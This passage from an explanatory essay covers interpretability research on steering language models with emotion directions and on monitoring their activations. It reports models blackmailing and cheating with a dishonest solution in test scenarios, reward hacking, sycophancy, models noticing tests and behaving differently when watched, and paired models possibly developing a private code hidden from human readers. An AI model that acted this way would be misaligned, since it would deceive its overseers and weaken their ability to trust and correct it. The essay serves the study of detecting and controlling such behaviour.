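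The evidence that desperation affects the model's behaviour without steering is weaker. Over six versions of the blackmail prompt, with 50 runs of each, the model blackmailed more often on the prompts that produced higher readings for "desperate". Six prompts is a small sample, and the prompts could differ in other ways that affect blackmail. The researchers also had to use an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. None of this is evidence about whether the model feels anything, a question Sofroniew and colleagues leave open.

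### Side effects

Increasing calm reduced both blackmail and cheating, but adding calm, happiness or love also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users when it shouldn't. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test with sealed, dated paintings. With "loving" at +0.1, the model encouraged the belief and called the paintings a gift. Subtracting these emotions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. An overseer who increased calm to stop an agent from cutting corners might therefore make it less willing to tell her she was wrong.

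Steering can also reduce a model's general ability. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) computed directions for traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to invent facts. They had a model answer the same questions twice, once with instructions to show a trait and once with instructions to avoid it, and took the difference between the average activations. Subtracting a direction after training weakened the trait but also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Adding the direction during training worked better, because the training then did less to build the trait into the model itself. The model kept most of its ability when the researchers stopped adding the direction.

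In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ability more widely with a method called E-STEER. It uses the same three scales as Subaharan's chatbot: valence, arousal and dominance. Each runs from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, converts the activations of the small model Qwen3-8B into a long list of units, only a few of which are active at once. Sun and colleagues ran the same tasks with different emotional labels, kept the units that consistently changed, and used them to build a direction for each scale.

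They steered an agent with separate parts for planning, for making decisions and for carrying out steps. Its success on whole tasks was highest at moderate settings and fell towards both extremes:

| Scale | Best setting for the whole task | Gain in success over neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | −3 | 16.0% |
| Arousal | +3 | 16.7% |
| Dominance | +3 | 28.0% |

These gains probably overstate the method's benefit, because Sun and colleagues picked the best of several settings after seeing the results, and some setting will usually beat neutral by luck. The differences between good and bad settings are harder to dismiss. For valence and dominance, the gap between the highest and lowest success rates was about 145 per cent of the average rate. If the average were 20 per cent, the gap would be 29 percentage points.

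The agent produced the most workable plans at a valence of −3 but was best at choosing between final answers at +3. The part that carried out the steps, mostly by using tools, hardly responded to emotion. A designer who gives an agent a single mood score may therefore improve one part while making another worse.

At a dominance of +6, the risk of unsafe output was on average 68 per cent lower than at neutral, but the model often gave a generic refusal, and its share of usable answers fell considerably. Lowering valence to −3 cut the risk by 53 per cent. These settings may not work in another model or against another kind of misconduct, since Claude blackmailed more with its nervousness removed, a change that seemed to make it more confident.

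Sun and colleagues checked whether their choice of units mattered. On a logic test, changing valence through the chosen units moved the results by 34.1 per cent of their average. Using random units instead moved them by only 3.4 per cent, so the effect was not just the result of disturbing the model. Replacing half of the chosen units with random ones moved the results by 6.6 per cent.

### Writing the mood into the prompt instead

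A scaffold can add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to be calm, which is much simpler than changing the model's activations. This doesn't require access to them, so it works with models available only through a website or API, and anyone who reads the prompt can see the request.

Prompting also beat every steering method tested in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways to make two of Google's small Gemma models bring chosen concepts into their replies. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, came second. A language model judged whether each reply included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Simple methods, such as taking a difference between averages, were among the best at detecting a concept in the activations. A follow-up, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), considerably narrowed the gap between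 steering and prompting. Its method for suppressing a concept also withstood prompts that got models to abandon written instructions.

These comparisons measured what a reply mentions, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent's mood or goal. Over a long run, the rest of the prompt can outweigh a written instruction, as it did for the agents that took over a badly invested fund. Steering acts on the activations at every step, so the agent's history can't outweigh it in the same way. Its effect could still weaken or cause other problems as the situation changes, and engineers would have to test for that.

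Steering also allows finer adjustment. Sun and colleagues note that language models often respond poorly to emotional values written as numbers, so Sentipolis puts its values into words. With steering, an engineer can raise the strength from 0.03 to 0.04 and know that the intervention is a third larger.

The two methods can be combined. A scaffold could store "calm: 0.04" in a file and pass the number to the steering code without changing the prompt. The steering strength would then be a hand-specified state variable that acts directly on the network. The overseer could read and set it exactly, but it would record how strongly the program was steering the model, not how calm the model was. Given the curves that Sun and colleagues found, she also couldn't assume that a higher number would produce more of the behaviour she wanted.

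### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what someone chose to look for, so if an agent's decision depends on something outside a list of 171 emotions, all 171 readings may look normal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that translates activations into ordinary text, without a list fixed in advance.

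Their method uses two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser V, turns an activation h into a written description. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the difference between the original and the reconstruction:

error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to recover, so training pushes the verbaliser to include it. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested.

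Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions showed that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output, and the researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods. This matters for every experiment that judges a model by its conduct, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines.

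The confirmation was necessary because a fluent description can be wrong. The verbaliser could add a plausible detail that isn't in the activation, and training would do little to stop it if the reconstructor learned to ignore such details. The two models could also develop a private code, a form of leakage in which sentences rather than concept values carry information that a human reader would miss, for example through an odd choice of adjective.

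Another method, the Jacobian lens, reads out single words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use it to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, including some that never appear in its output. They argue that these concepts are a small, privileged part of what the model represents, on top of much more automatic processing. If so, even a perfect reading of them would leave much room for bypass.

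The lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, estimates how small changes in a model's activations would affect what it computes later, and averages these estimates over many positions in text. Some positions were so noisy that they corrupted the average. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that mostly discards these positions and filters out spurious words. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. An auditor using the July version would have had no easy way to tell which words were spurious.

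### Monitors in use

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic wants such tools now. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but it now concentrates on safety research that could be useful within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

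One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The same trend would make named variables in a scaffold less useful for oversight, because the more a model can work out between reading the prompt and writing its reply, the less of its decision-making has to appear in anything the scaffold stores.

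Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even a fairly good monitor could fall short of that standard. Suppose an agent cheats in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the cheating but gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest runs. In 100,000 runs, it would catch 90 of the 100 cases of cheating and miss 10. It would also flag 999 honest runs, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be real. It would still be very useful for choosing which runs to examine more closely.

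Simpler probes can do some of this work with fewer resources. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear signal in models' activations accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons, the network's own units, with no further training. These steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which suggests that a good way to change a model is not always the best way to read it.

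### Two readings of desperation

An operator can check the arithmetic behind Springdrift's desperation score by hand, and the score takes very little computation. Finding the "desperate" direction required more than a thousand stories and access to the network, and its reading is an estimate that can be wrong in ways an operator could not find by checking a formula.

But the direction can respond to things the score leaves out. In one programming session, the reading for "desperate" rose when Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. A score that counts failures and rejections would not register a shrinking token budget. In the adding task, the score and the reading might have agreed at first, since the tests kept failing and the reading rose with each attempt. Once the dishonest solution passed, the reading fell, and a score based on failures would presumably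 have started to recover too. An overseer who checked either one only at the end would have seen an agent that no longer seemed to be in difficulty.

McDermott's objection applies to both labels because people chose them, but Anthropic's researchers can answer it better. If they renamed the direction G1073, an outsider could still look at the passages that activate it, the words it promotes and the behaviour it changes, and choose a name close to "desperate". If Springdrift's score were renamed in the same way, an outsider would more likely guess "recent failures", which describes the score more accurately than its current label.

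However, a direction's label may become inaccurate when the model is trained further. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same directions on the model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, and assumed that the directions still meant the same thing. Their results were consistent with that assumption, but an overseer would have to check it again after each round of training. Springdrift's formula, by contrast, stays the same until someone edits it.

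An experiment could run an agent like Springdrift on a model with accessible activations and log both the score in the prompt and the model's internal reading along the "desperate" direction at every step. Researchers could then change only the score, for instance from 10 to 80, and see whether the internal reading and the rate of cheating also change. If neither did, the score would be a record of the agent's recent failures that has no effect on the model. If the cheating changed but the internal reading didn't, the score would be affecting the model by some route that the "desperate" direction doesn't capture.
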